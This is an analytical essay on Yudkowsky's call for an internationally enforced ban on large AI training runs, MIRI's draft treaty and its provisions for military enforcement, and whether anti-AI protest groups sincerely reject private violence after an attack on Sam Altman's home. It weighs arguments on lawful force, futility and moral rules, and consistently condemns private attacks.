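The commenters who argued about Elmore's trials were asking whether someone who rejects violence can call for state force. Yudkowsky has faced the same question since March 2023, when he wrote in TIME that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, he wrote that Altman should fear neither violence beyond the ordinary force of the law "nor fire in the night". He sees no conflict between the two statements, because governments would threaten the airstrike openly, under a rule that any country could obey, while someone with a petrol bomb offers the victim no such rule.

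### The TIME article

Yudkowsky was responding to the Future of Life Institute's letter, which asked for a six-month pause. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. In TIME, he proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big clusters of specialised chips, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use for training.

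He proposed the airstrike for a case in which a country outside the agreement built a cluster. He wrote that other countries should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war. He also wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI ranked above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs.

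The article came up at a White House press briefing, and many people online called it an incitement to violence. The press focused on the nuclear passage. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, reports Yudkowsky's ranking fairly but leaves out his reason, which is that the AI would kill everyone, including the people who would survive a nuclear war. Readers will find the ranking almost obvious if they accept that premise and reckless if they don't.

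Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had never proposed a nuclear strike. The nuclear risk he had in mind was that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after conventional weapons destroyed one of its data centres. When one critic objected that bombing a country that never signed a treaty does not enforce it, Yudkowsky agreed that most treaties bind only their signatories and that his proposal would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent.

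He wrote that threatening sanctions or war is "not very morally distinct" from using them, even if the threat never has to be carried out. He said he had been blunt about this downside so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty wasn't worth it.

One commenter, who put the chance of extinction below 20%, called the moratorium plan insane, while another thought it could be justified even at 10 to 20%. Measured only in lives, cutting the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points would save about 800 million people on average. A nuclear war that killed four billion would cancel that gain if the moratorium made such a war 20 percentage points more likely. But nobody can measure either probability, and the calculation assumes that the moratorium would work.

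### The misquotations and the retraction

In his April 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky complains that opponents quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", a phrase he never used. He says his actual wording made clear that he meant states defending a ban that was already working, and "absolutely not some guy with a truck bomb".

He is right to object that the quotation is invented. As a paraphrase, it is less outrageous than he suggests, because an airstrike on a data centre is a bombing. But it leaves out who would do the bombing and under what conditions, so a reader could easily picture a private attack.

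Yudkowsky also calls "nuking datacenters" a fabrication, but his record supports him less on this point. Before the TIME article, in off-the-cuff remarks imagining a world that survived, he wondered how it had reached the point where the United States and China signed a treaty under which both would use nuclear weapons. When a reader raised this under the 2026 essay, another replied with Yudkowsky's retraction. He said there that he had forgotten making the remark, had been picturing a finished state of the world rather than proposing a policy, and wished he hadn't said it. "I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example," he wrote.

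That is a full retraction, and quoting the remark without it is unfair. But a critic who remembers him talking about a treaty backed by nuclear weapons has not made it up. Yudkowsky would have done better to mention both the remark and the apology in the essay.

### The distinction, premise by premise

Yudkowsky opens the essay with a joke by the writer P. J. O'Rourke, who said that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, because a person who won't pay is fined, then jailed, and then shot if he tries to escape. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that it doesn't make the tax collector a bandit.

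1. All law rests on force in the end.
2. In a well-run state, that force comes from a short list of authorised sources, such as the national government and the city, and people can learn their rules.
3. People who follow the rules can avoid the force. Someone who pays his taxes does not get shot.
4. Private violence can come from anyone, for reasons that the victim has no way to learn, so people can't reliably predict or avoid it.
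5. People are therefore right to feel less endangered by someone who calls for a law than by someone who calls for violence in the streets.
6. Superintelligence built in any country could kill people in every other, so a ban has to apply everywhere.
7. Only governments acting together can apply force that widely and reliably.

If all this is true, a person can consistently call for a ban backed by military force and condemn anyone who attacks an AI company. Yudkowsky separately argues that private attacks could not stop AI.

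The essay supports only the claim that calling for a law is a different act from calling for an attack. It does not show that a ban would be just, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of his harvest lives under a rule that is predictable but terrible. In 2023 Yudkowsky had already written that not all lawful force is good and not all unlawful force is bad, and allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery.

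The distinction between state force and private violence relies on an ordinary sense of the word "violence". Most people who say they oppose violence don't mean that the police should let a mugger go. Yudkowsky uses the word in the same way. In February 2023, before his TIME article, he specified that by violence he meant "individuals initiating force", so he did not invent the definition to escape the later row over airstrikes.

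### How a threat is supposed to prevent its own use

Yudkowsky wants the force behind a ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". In his example, North Korea, which he says has about fifty nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a data centre that no inspector can enter. Diplomats tell its government that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. If North Korea believes them, it complies and nobody fires anything. Ideally, it would have known this beforehand and never started building.

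If North Korea doesn't believe the other powers, they launch their missiles, and it has to decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky doubts that it would, because its leaders know how that would end for them. He adds that fear of a nuclear strike should not stop the other powers from protecting a ban that keeps everyone alive.

The scheme depends on what governments believe about the chance of a strike and about superintelligence. Suppose a government would lose $10 billion if an airstrike destroyed its hidden data centre, and would gain $30 billion if the centre survived. If it considers only money, it will build unless it thinks the chance of a strike is above 75%. A government that expects superintelligence to let it rule the world stands to gain far more, so only near certainty of a strike would deter it. If it comes to believe that superintelligence would kill its own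 leaders too, it no longer expects to gain and hardly needs to be threatened.

Yudkowsky says this is why he wrote so plainly about airstrikes. He notes that, on one view of 1939, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings as a sign of softness. A commenter disputed this history, saying that Hitler relied on his foreign minister, Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself and Hitler that the British were bluffing. If the commenter is right, blunter language might not have helped, because Hitler understood the warnings but doubted that Britain would act on them.

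Other critics have the same doubt about an AI treaty. One pointed to the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Ukraine gave up its nuclear warheads in return for promises about its sovereignty, and to Russia's later invasions. North Korea signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb anyway. A defender of the proposal answered that North Korea took 21 years from signing the treaty to its first test, so the treaty seems to have achieved something. That is a reasonable defence of arms control in general, but it helps less with AI, because advocates of a ban think that a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal.

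### The draft treaty

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has put the idea into legal language in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The text appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI says the people who had asked for concrete proposals included members of both houses of Congress. The drafters describe the text as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law.

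MIRI's *Article XII* authorises any member state to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to. This applies whether or not the offender has signed the treaty. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or use military force to destroy the hardware.

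Several limits apply to a member that uses force:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate.
- The member must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime.
- It must publicly name the targeted activities and assets and say what would make it stop.
- It must stop once the threat has gone.
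- An executive council reviews the action afterwards.

The trigger is fairly predictable by Yudkowsky's own test. The draft treats unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government does not have to guess how others will interpret its intentions. It also requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a government can check whether it has passed that threshold by counting its chips.

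The response is much less predictable. A single member can judge the evidence for itself and strike before anyone reviews the decision. MIRI's technical governance team revised the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which puts the United States and China in charge. The executive council would at first consist of those two countries and decide by unanimous consent, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). So it seems either country could block a finding that its own airstrike was unjustified. Smaller countries might reasonably feel that they knew what rules they had to follow, but not what rules the two powers enforcing them had to follow.

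The legal basis is also shaky. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and says that superintelligence may require states to act first. But Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training an AI model is an armed attack, however dangerous the model. MIRI's precedents include sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states act against weapons programmes they fear, but not that a clear threat makes force unnecessary, since each case involved either force or sanctions.

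A commenter who goes by Elizabeth asked what a treaty adds, given that a powerful country could announce that it will bomb anyone who builds a forbidden data centre. Under the draft treaty, members promise not to treat a properly limited strike as aggression and not to retaliate, which matters if the alternative is a war between nuclear powers. They also accept inspections, so a country under false suspicion has a way to clear itself, and they get access to chips that non-members don't.

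### How the wording softened

The book's website is nearly as blunt as the TIME article. In the notes to its draft treaty, MIRI writes that "narrowly targeted airstrikes" should be a last resort after all diplomacy has failed, but must be available. MIRI acknowledges that a treaty could leave this implicit, as similar agreements often do. It made this explicit because it thinks deterrence is central to the plan and works better when everyone understands it, and because explicit rules can include safeguards against abuse.

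The 2025 revision keeps Article XII almost word for word. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version under the same title at a 2026 conference, and its main text is vaguer. They write that enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions, and that countries could then escalate to "other means at their disposal". They specify only in the full report that these include military strikes.

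In May 2026, a month after the attack on Altman's home, MIRI published its summary of the agreement for general readers. The summary presents the agreement as a way to "avert military conflict", because governments that grasp the danger might otherwise attack each other's projects without any agreed procedure. It still says that states could carry out targeted cyber and military operations if other methods fail. The policy is the same as in 2025, but the summary emphasizes preventing war more.

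The term "Protective Actions" fits poorly with Yudkowsky's own principles. In 2023 he cited George Orwell's warning that governments use vague phrases to hide the harm their policies cause, and "Protective Actions" is a vague phrase for bombing a building. In MIRI's defence, treaties need general terms, and Article XII lists the actions this one covers.

### Objections to the distinction

The oldest objection is that state force kills people just as private violence does. One critic of the 2023 article said they could not understand people who stop recognising violence once the authorities commit it, citing Breonna Taylor, whom police shot dead in her home in Kentucky in 2020. Yudkowsky grants much of this, writing that a bullet leaves just as big a hole if the person who fired it wears "a tidy uniform". He would presumably also say that Taylor's death was terrible partly because she could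 have done nothing to avoid it. Real police forces vary in how predictable they are, so lawful and unlawful force differ in degree. But that difference can be very large, and most people would rather live under an imperfect police force than among armed strangers who each enforce their own rules.

Some states, however, are hardly more predictable than the strangers. Yudkowsky prudently limits his claim to "a high-functioning ideal state", but existing governments, which may not meet that standard, would have to enforce a treaty. If their officials can make exceptions whenever they like, they cannot reliably uphold a rule that everyone must be able to learn.

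North Korea's government could avoid an airstrike by closing its data centre, but a technician on the night shift could not close it, might not be free to resign, and might never hear the warning. Under Article XII, the attacking country may even delay its public statement until security permits. As in most wars, the force would be predictable for the rulers but not for the people most likely to die. A supporter can answer that far more people would die if the data centre produced a superintelligence, but that answer relies on the stakes rather than on predictability.

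A commenter on the 2026 essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. The commenter argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms the Crown was violating, not because it had been part of the state. The commenter concluded that we should neither expect nor hope that sane people will hold back from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

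Others argued over the American Revolution. One said that if declaring yourself sovereign were enough, any individual could do it and then claim a right to fight the police. Another rejected the idea that a government loses its legitimacy as soon as people can feasibly rebel, and noted that the American colonists, like Parliament, had appealed to specific rights with precedents in English law. The example of Parliament supports Yudkowsky's position more than it undermines it. Parliament had an army under command, published its orders and collected taxes, so people could learn what it wanted of them, which they cannot do with a lone attacker. The example shows that legitimacy need not come from the existing ruler, but it does not excuse someone who throws a bottle of petrol at a house.

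It also applies to Yudkowsky's own proposal. A coalition that bombed North Korea would have no recognised authority over the country, which had never agreed to its rules. The coalition could claim legitimacy only because it had announced a clear rule and applied it to everyone, so its position would be much closer to Parliament's than to a policeman's. Yudkowsky's case would be stronger if he relied on the rule being clear, announced and applied to everyone, and put less weight on states being the ones to use force.

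Readers may also fail to keep the distinction in mind. One commenter, who was not hostile, followed each step of the essay but still found it "surprisingly very unintuitive" that lawful and unlawful violence differ at all. A frightened reader who is told that stopping AI is worth risking nuclear war may well wonder why it doesn't also justify breaking a window. Yudkowsky answers that vagueness would be worse, because opponents would make up the missing details and foreign governments might misjudge the threat. That is a good reason to be clear with governments, but it is less obvious that a magazine article for the general public needed the sentence about nuclear exchange, since it could have proposed the treaty without it.

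### Other advocates of a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a prohibition on development until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe. It does not mention enforcement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft from outside MIRI's series, borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither of which authorises one member to bomb another.

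Protest leaders who have talked about force have tended to use the language of criminal law. Kirchner spoke of attempted murder, and Elmore of "Nuremberg trials". Governments would also need police to carry out Stop AI's demand that they destroy every general-purpose model, at least if a company refused.

A campaigner who asks for a ban without discussing enforcement avoids headlines like Vice's, but her audience can't tell how much force she would accept. Even people who shared most of Yudkowsky's fears disagreed about whether discussing enforcement was wise. One sympathetic writer said in 2023 that he would have made the same request for an international agreement but left out the two widely quoted sentences. He also admitted that the article's boldness might have been why the White House noticed it.

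## Rejecting violence because it is wrong or because it would fail

Under Yudkowsky's defence of lawful force, someone can consistently want governments to enforce a ban and condemn a man with a petrol bomb. But this defence gives the man no reason to stop if he is sure that everyone will otherwise die. Yudkowsky's main answer to him is that attacks on AI companies would not save anyone. Others in the movement answer that such attacks are wrong whether or not they would work. Both answers are grounds for the same public commitment to nonviolence, but only the second still applies for someone who becomes convinced that an attack would succeed.

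### Three grounds for the same promise

People can reject violence because it is wrong in itself or because it would fail or make things worse. They can also keep to a rule against it even when they think they have found an exception, because people who think they have found one are usually mistaken.

Suppose three friends never drive after drinking. Alice thinks it is wrong to put strangers at risk. Bill thinks the police would catch him. Chloe knows that alcohol makes people overrate their own driving, so she decided while sober never to trust her judgement on the question after a drink. If the police stop patrolling, Bill may start driving home from the pub, while Alice and Chloe will still take a taxi.

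Most of the statements after the April 2026 attack on Altman's home rejected violence as wrong, generally without arguing why. The Future of Life Institute called the attack "utterly indefensible", which rules out a defence based on results. PauseAI gave the brief reason that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman. Elmore told Goldman that her group was pursuing "democratic change through democratic means". She was describing her work in Washington, but the phrase suggests another moral objection, that an attacker tries to settle by force a question the public should decide.

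Stop AI has rejected violence both as wrong and as futile. Its November 2025 statement about Kirchner, reprinted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, paired nonviolence with "protecting human life", the group's stated reason for wanting a ban. After the attack on Altman's home, its coleader Valerie Sizemore said "Violence will not help", according to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026).

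PauseAI's stated reasons have changed the most. In its protest code, PauseAI defends nonviolence mainly as a matter of reputation, but in its later essay it called attacks like the one on Altman "morally wrong". It added that it avoids personal attacks because it considers them unethical, and "not because it doesn't support our goals". That sentence may be mostly about insults, but a group that rejects insults on principle presumably rejects arson on principle too. One reader replied approvingly, but opposed violence for the strategic reason that PauseAI had disclaimed. The reader said violence would not solve the problem of the race, and advised others to leave emotion out of it and "follow the best path to achieve the goal".

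Mowshowitz deliberately condemned the attack on more than one ground, calling it immoral, illegal and useless, and wrote that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". He meant private violence, since he makes an exception for the state's enforcement of the law.

### The sceptic's argument

Critics often claim that people who fear extinction cannot consistently reject violence. Their argument goes roughly like this:

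1. You believe that AI will probably kill everyone.
2. Violence is permissible if it would help to prevent that.
3. Violence against AI companies would help to prevent it.
4. So you ought to think that such violence is permissible.
5. But you publicly reject it.
6. So your rejection is insincere, your beliefs are inconsistent, or you don't really expect extinction.

Mowshowitz collected several versions of this complaint from social media. One person wrote that it "is not coherent" to say that Altman will cause human extinction but that nobody may stop him by force. Another said that hurting Altman was either completely insane or totally sensible, and told the movement to pick one. A third called its members cowards who "believe in nothing". Dossier's opinion piece *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* makes the same complaint about the movement's ideas rather than its members, describing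 "an ideology with no logical ceiling on justified action".

The argument is a poor test of sincerity even if the first three premises are true. People don't do everything they consider permissible. Someone might think an attack was justified and still be unwilling to spend her life in prison, or unable to bring herself to hurt anyone. The critic who called the movement's members cowards partly concedes this, because a coward can sincerely hold a belief and fail to act on it.

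A LessWrong post written before the attack, *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it*, describes what it is like to face this argument. Its author believes in the extinction risk and is "obviously not doing violence about it", and so knows from experience that the inference fails. Nobody else can check this, so the conversation turns to whether the author is lying. The author still has some sympathy for the critics, because ideas that incite drastic acts are dangerous and people sensibly resist them before examining them closely. But the author thinks this resistance is mistaken here, because most people who accept the whole set of ideas don't become violent.

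Yudkowsky mocks a different version in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He writes that some people think a belief in extinction must be false because it could be used to argue for violence. This is plainly mistaken, because whether a machine could kill everyone doesn't depend on what frightened people would do if they believed it could.

People who reject violence on moral grounds deny the second premise, those who reject it as futile deny the third, and Mowshowitz denies both. The rule is harder to place, because someone who holds it can admit that both premises might be true in some imaginable case while denying that a human being who feels sure of them is entitled to act on that feeling.

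PauseAI's optimism about getting a pause doesn't deny the first premise, because someone can think a pause achievable and still expect extinction without one.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks an attack would fail

Yudkowsky's reason for wanting a worldwide ban also counts against local attacks. He argues that someone who drove every AI company out of his city would not protect his family, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could still kill them.

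He also thinks the people and companies are replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided to shut it down, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one company, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed, because customers already want more chips than Nvidia can make. No single researcher holds an essential secret. If one of them choked on a chicken bone, Yudkowsky writes, someone else would find another piece of the puzzle a few months later.

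In many other causes, partial success helps. Stopping one coal-fired power station, for example, leaves slightly less carbon dioxide in the air. But Yudkowsky says that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people.

He then argues that desperation doesn't make violence effective. A parent whose child has terminal cancer might be 50% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis, but killing puppies won't cure the child either way. "There is no sin so great that it just has to be helpful," he writes. In his historical example, people in 1945 feared that nuclear weapons would spread and that countries would eventually use them. They built an international system to limit the spread, rather than attacking the owners of uranium-mining companies to prove how worried they were.

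One reader thought that the puppies would not persuade the sort of person who throws a petrol bomb. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but Altman has some influence over AI, and an attacker probably reasons that removing part of the cause must gain some time. The reader suggested using the example of a father who kills smokers so that his daughter's cancer won't return. This is a better example because the father is right that smoking causes cancer, but his conclusion still doesn't follow.

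A reply to *If you really believed X* divides the third premise into three claims: that the violence a person is capable of would meaningfully change the outcome or its timing, that the people he could reach matter to the outcome, and that the backlash would not make things worse. The writer gave less than a 1% chance that losing every top executive at the leading companies would stop AI development, and thought violence was more than 50% likely to set the cause back. Those are guesses, but the argument needs all three claims, so a critic has to defend each of them.

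Yudkowsky's argument is weakest on delay. Another reader of his essay pointed out that a few extra months might be enough to pass a law or make a breakthrough in safety research. The reader was defending local campaigns, but the point applies to anything that slows AI down. Yudkowsky concedes that delay would bring "slightly more time" but treats that time as worthless. He dismisses it too quickly, given that he hopes governments will eventually agree on a treaty.

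The better answer is that an attack would do more harm than the delay would do good. Suppose an attack gained one month, and each extra month made an effective treaty 0.1 percentage points more likely. If public disgust at the attack made the treaty one percentage point less likely, the harm would be ten times the benefit. These numbers are invented, but by this reasoning Yudkowsky doesn't need to claim that violence achieves nothing. One commenter made a similar point, warning that if Yudkowsky overstated the claim, people drawn to violence would dismiss the essay as persuasion.

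*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a LessWrong post, lists 18 reasons why violence would increase the risk of extinction and makes no moral argument. For example, frightened executives would hurry to finish their work, and governments would move decisions about AI into secret meetings. China's government, which does not tolerate private political violence, would probably stop dealing with the movement, making a treaty less likely. The post also argues that any situation can get worse, and that raising the chance of extinction from 98% to 99% would still be a catastrophic loss. That last point is a useful reply to someone who thinks he has nothing to lose.

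Few of the 18 reasons come with evidence, and all of them support the same conclusion. The author had used two AI models to look for mistakes and got a suggestion from one to include the best case for violence, but understandably left it out for fear that someone would quote it out of context. As a commenter observed, however, people who support terrorism are unlikely to correct the post, so its errors may survive. Any public argument that violence would fail has the same problem. Such arguments may well be right, but they have faced less criticism than most.

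Another commenter doubted that the movement's reputation would suffer much, because a violent group would probably be separate from the mainstream, as extreme environmental groups are. The events of April 2026 are evidence against this, because commentators blamed PauseAI within days for the actions of a man whose only link to the group was using its public server.

### Whether the promise would lapse

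Someone who rejects violence only because it would fail has no reason to reject it if he comes to think it would work. Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay noticed this. One reported that people had responded to such arguments by asking whether terrorism would be justified if it were a practical way to stop AI.

Another person asked what people should do "when the Law refuses to act", and whether any moral principle makes private violence always wrong. Someone answered that, from Yudkowsky's perspective, extinction follows, "hopefully" with some dignity. The same person added that beating the American and Chinese militaries would be much harder than winning the argument over legislation.

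The bluntest critic thought that any act is legitimate if it actually lowers the chance of extinction. The critic called the essay "a cop-out" because Yudkowsky had not shown when an exception would arise, but didn't say that violence was the right answer now. Another reader replied that China might be only a year or two behind the United States, and that attacks would weaken the safety teams inside AI companies and make a treaty harder to reach. This reader may have given good reasons why violence would fail, but didn't address what Yudkowsky would think if it would work.

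In practice, Yudkowsky's argument would not easily stop applying, because it depends on there being many companies, researchers and countries with computers, and a campaign's setbacks don't change that. But a person's opinion of the argument can change quickly. If Hall's account of Kirchner's impatience is right, Kirchner seems to have treated nonviolence as a method that had to work by a certain time.

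Mowshowitz thinks critics are unfair to people who stress that violence would fail. He describes a critic who hears someone call violence ineffective without also calling it immoral, and concludes that this person would use it if it worked. If the person does call it immoral, the critic complains that they haven't promised to condemn it even if it worked. Mowshowitz compares this to asking a partner, "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and getting angry at having had to ask. He says people talk about futility because it isn't obvious, whereas almost everyone already agrees that violence is immoral.

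He is right that silence about morality is weak evidence of bad intentions. Yudkowsky also wrote that he had a reason to emphasize futility, since some people would find an appeal to the movement's good morals unconvincing, while the argument from futility "answers for all". Someone already planning an attack has probably persuaded himself that it is justified, so repeating that it is wrong may not change his mind.

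But emphasizing that violence would fail can alarm everyone else. One commenter who liked the essay suggested that people feel uneasy when they read a long argument that terrorism wouldn't work instead of a short statement that it is wrong, because the writer no longer seems to be following ordinary moral rules. Readers who can't follow the reasoning don't know what the writer might conclude next. Yudkowsky could have said in one sentence that attacking Altman would be wrong even if it worked.

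### A rule for people who think they are the exception

According to the same commenter, when people asked Yudkowsky on Twitter whether terrorism would be worth it if it were practical, he replied that he had not said that. He linked to his 2008 essay *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which is about people who seize power for the good of everyone else.

Yudkowsky argues that evolution has shaped people to sincerely believe they are acting for their tribe when they are benefiting themselves. A revolutionary may honestly think he would rule better than the present king, and then behave just like him. If human brains produce this belief whether or not it is true, having the belief is poor evidence that it is true. Yudkowsky calls this "running on corrupted hardware".

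He therefore recommends the rule "do not murder even for the good of the tribe", which sounds like a contradiction. He deliberately avoids saying that people should not murder when it *seems* to benefit the tribe, because anyone could evade that rule by replying that in his own case the benefit is real.

Despite its title, the essay bases its case against killing on consequences. Yudkowsky says he tries to obey the ordinary prohibitions but doesn't think they are right in themselves. He argues that people who reason case by case about when to kill get terrible results, so following the rule against it has better consequences. He calls this consequentialism "at one meta-level up".

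Suppose, for example, that people sometimes become certain that killing one person would save five. The killing saves a net four lives when they are right and takes one when they are wrong. If fewer than one in five of them are right, a rule against ever killing saves lives overall, even though four more people die whenever someone who was right obeys it.

This reasoning is harder to defend when extinction is at stake. If an attack could save eight billion people by killing one, the attacker would apparently need to be right only once in eight billion times for the expected lives saved to equal those lost. But a mistaken attack could also make a treaty less likely and so raise the chance that everyone dies, which would put billions of lives on both sides of the calculation. This reply is sound, but it relies on the claim that violence backfires, so at the highest stakes the rule is not fully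 independent of the futility argument.

A second reply doesn't depend on how AI politics works. Anyone who expects an apocalypse can make the same calculation. A society that accepted it as a justification would have to excuse attacks by every sect that had set a date for the end of the world, and nearly all of their predictions would be wrong.

The essay also fits a lone attacker imperfectly. Yudkowsky is mainly worried about people who gain power through supposedly selfless acts, and someone who throws a petrol bomb at a house is more likely to go to prison. The attacker may be drawn by the thought of being a hero, but he may also be lonely, badly informed or mentally ill. The rule is useful in those cases too, because it requires only that people who feel certain about killing are usually wrong, whatever the cause.

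The commenter who described readers' unease tentatively suggested another defence of the rule, which is that people still need to trust each other at the end of the world, and may need to most then. This seems right at least for AI. Company engineers and foreign officials would have to work with people who think their projects could kill everyone, and they could hardly do that if they suspected each of those people of waiting for a good enough reason to attack them.

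### If an attack would work

In a hypothetical case, Maria knows for certain that a machine will kill everyone tomorrow. She has appealed to every authority and none will act. One unlawful act would prevent the disaster permanently but kill one innocent person. Nobody will copy her, and no worse machine will follow.

Someone who thinks violence is wrong without exception must say that Maria should refuse, even though the innocent person would then die with everyone else. If Mowshowitz means "No exceptions" literally, he must say this too. Many people who call violence wrong in itself would probably make an exception in a case this extreme. Neither PauseAI nor the Future of Life Institute has said what it would do, and it would be unreasonable to expect a press release to cover this.

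The futility argument can't help Maria decide, because in the story the act will work. That isn't a reason for her to go ahead. She would need some other principle to decide, and someone whose only reason for rejecting violence was futility would not have one.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay considers a similar case, in which pushing one person in front of a train will certainly save five. He replies that no human being can be that certain, so the answer for a perfectly reliable mind is not an answer for people. He then admits that this seems to him like "a dodge", because people can be forced into such choices. He also says he would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI that had found no better option judged that it should sacrifice one to save five. So his rule does not show that Maria would be wrong if she really knew all this.

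If Maria instead only *believes* these things, she feels just as certain, but she may have misjudged the machine, the authorities or the effect of what she plans to do. The moral objection still applies, and the rule now clearly forbids her to act. The futility argument is correct if her plan would fail, but it can't restrain her, because she has already considered it and decided that her case is different.

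Real attackers are always in this second position. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay partly addresses "impressionable young people" who see themselves as humanity's defenders. Its argument that executives are replaceable may convince most of them, but it should have included a paragraph from the 2008 essay for any reader who concludes that Altman can't be replaced.

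## Whether outsiders have reason to believe the commitments

Outsiders can't see whether the leaders of PauseAI or Stop AI reject violence in private. Outsiders have to judge from the leaders' words and actions, and the actions are usually much better evidence.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if an insincere speaker could make it as easily as a sincere one, which makes it weak evidence that the speaker means it. A "costly signal" is conduct that an insincere group would find too burdensome to imitate.

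Suppose the leaders of 50 protest groups sincerely reject violence, while the leaders of another 50 would privately welcome an attack on an AI company but find it useful to deny this. All 100 groups publish a statement condemning violence, because any group that refused would lose donors and attract police attention. Someone who reads one of these statements should still think the group is 50% likely to be sincere.

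Suppose every group discovers that one of its own members is planning an attack. Thirty of the 50 sincere groups report him to the police, while the other 20 hesitate or try to talk him out of it. Only five of the insincere groups report him. Of the 35 groups that made a report, 30 are sincere, so an observer who hears that a group made a report should raise her estimate that it is sincere to about 86%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

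The result depends heavily on how many insincere groups would also call the police. Some might do it to avoid blame, or because the member had become a danger to them too. If 20 of the insincere groups would call, the estimate rises only to 60%. Stop AI's calls about Kirchner are hard to interpret, because he had allegedly just beaten its leader and the members had their own safety to consider. Its later warning to the AI companies is stronger evidence, because Stop AI was protecting people it regards as opponents and was bound to get bad publicity. But the warning also gave it some protection from blame if Kirchner did attack someone.

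Stop AI's members have gone to jail, and Reichstadter went without food for 30 days. People rarely do such things for a danger they don't believe in, so these sacrifices are good evidence that they fear AI, but not that they would stop short of violence. According to Techdirt, a podcast promoted its October 2024 interview with Kirchner by quoting him as saying "I'm willing to DIE for this". He was probably sincere, but a year later he allegedly gave up on nonviolence.

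General promises have another weakness. Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* reports that people who reject political violence in general seem more willing to endorse particular acts of it, and may set their principles aside when the target is someone they fear. Many members of these groups have reason to fear Sam Altman's work, so the leaders' condemnation of the attack on his home was slightly more informative than their earlier promises. But it is weak evidence of what ordinary members thought.

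Members' opinions could well differ from the official line. After the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare was killed in December 2024, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 told pollsters that the killing was at least somewhat acceptable (Veilleux-Lepage 2026, *Beyond Misuse*). PauseAI and Stop AI could survey their own members anonymously, asking the same question about the attack on Altman, and promise in advance to publish the result. Because a bad result would embarrass them, that promise would give outsiders more reason to believe them than another condemnation would.

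### Sincerity, control and influence

Critics and defenders of the groups often argue past each other because they run together three questions:

- Do the leaders sincerely reject violence?
- Can they control the people around them?
- Does their message make violence by strangers more or less likely?

Outsiders need to judge separately whether a group's leaders are sincere, whether its members are nonviolent, and whether the group makes violence more or less likely. A sincere leader may have a cofounder who punches people. A group whose members never hurt anyone may still publish a video that frightens a stranger into an attack. Even leaders who secretly hoped for violence might prevent some by giving angry people peaceful work, such as handing out leaflets.

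After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI stressed that none of the suspect's 34 messages contained an explicit call to violence. This is relevant to what its moderators could have known about him, but not to whether anything he read on the server had affected him. Nirit Weiss-Blatt infers less often than other critics do that the movement's influence shows its commitments to be insincere, since she blames it for that influence and not for advocating violence. If she is right about the influence, the groups have a serious problem, but their promises could still be sincere.

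The evidence for the leaders' sincerity is fairly good, and some of the best comes from Weiss-Blatt. She has followed PauseAI and Stop AI for years and keeps copies of podcasts and posts that people in the movement have since deleted. In her Techdirt article, the worst remark about violence she quotes from a leader is Reichstadter's, about AI developers and bullets, and Stop AI has since removed him. If PauseAI's leaders had a habit of hinting at violence, she would probably have found it.

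Outsiders have less reason to trust the leaders' control over members, because Kirchner was himself a leader. Neither group has any control over a stranger who reads its posts but never joins.

### Five tests of conduct

Outsiders can check whether a group set its rules before anything went wrong, notices danger, enforces the rules when doing so hurts the group, and admits awkward facts. They can also check how it behaves over several years.

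| Test | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules set beforehand | Detailed protest code, with a heading for one by early 2024 | Short promises, including a ban on jokes about violence |
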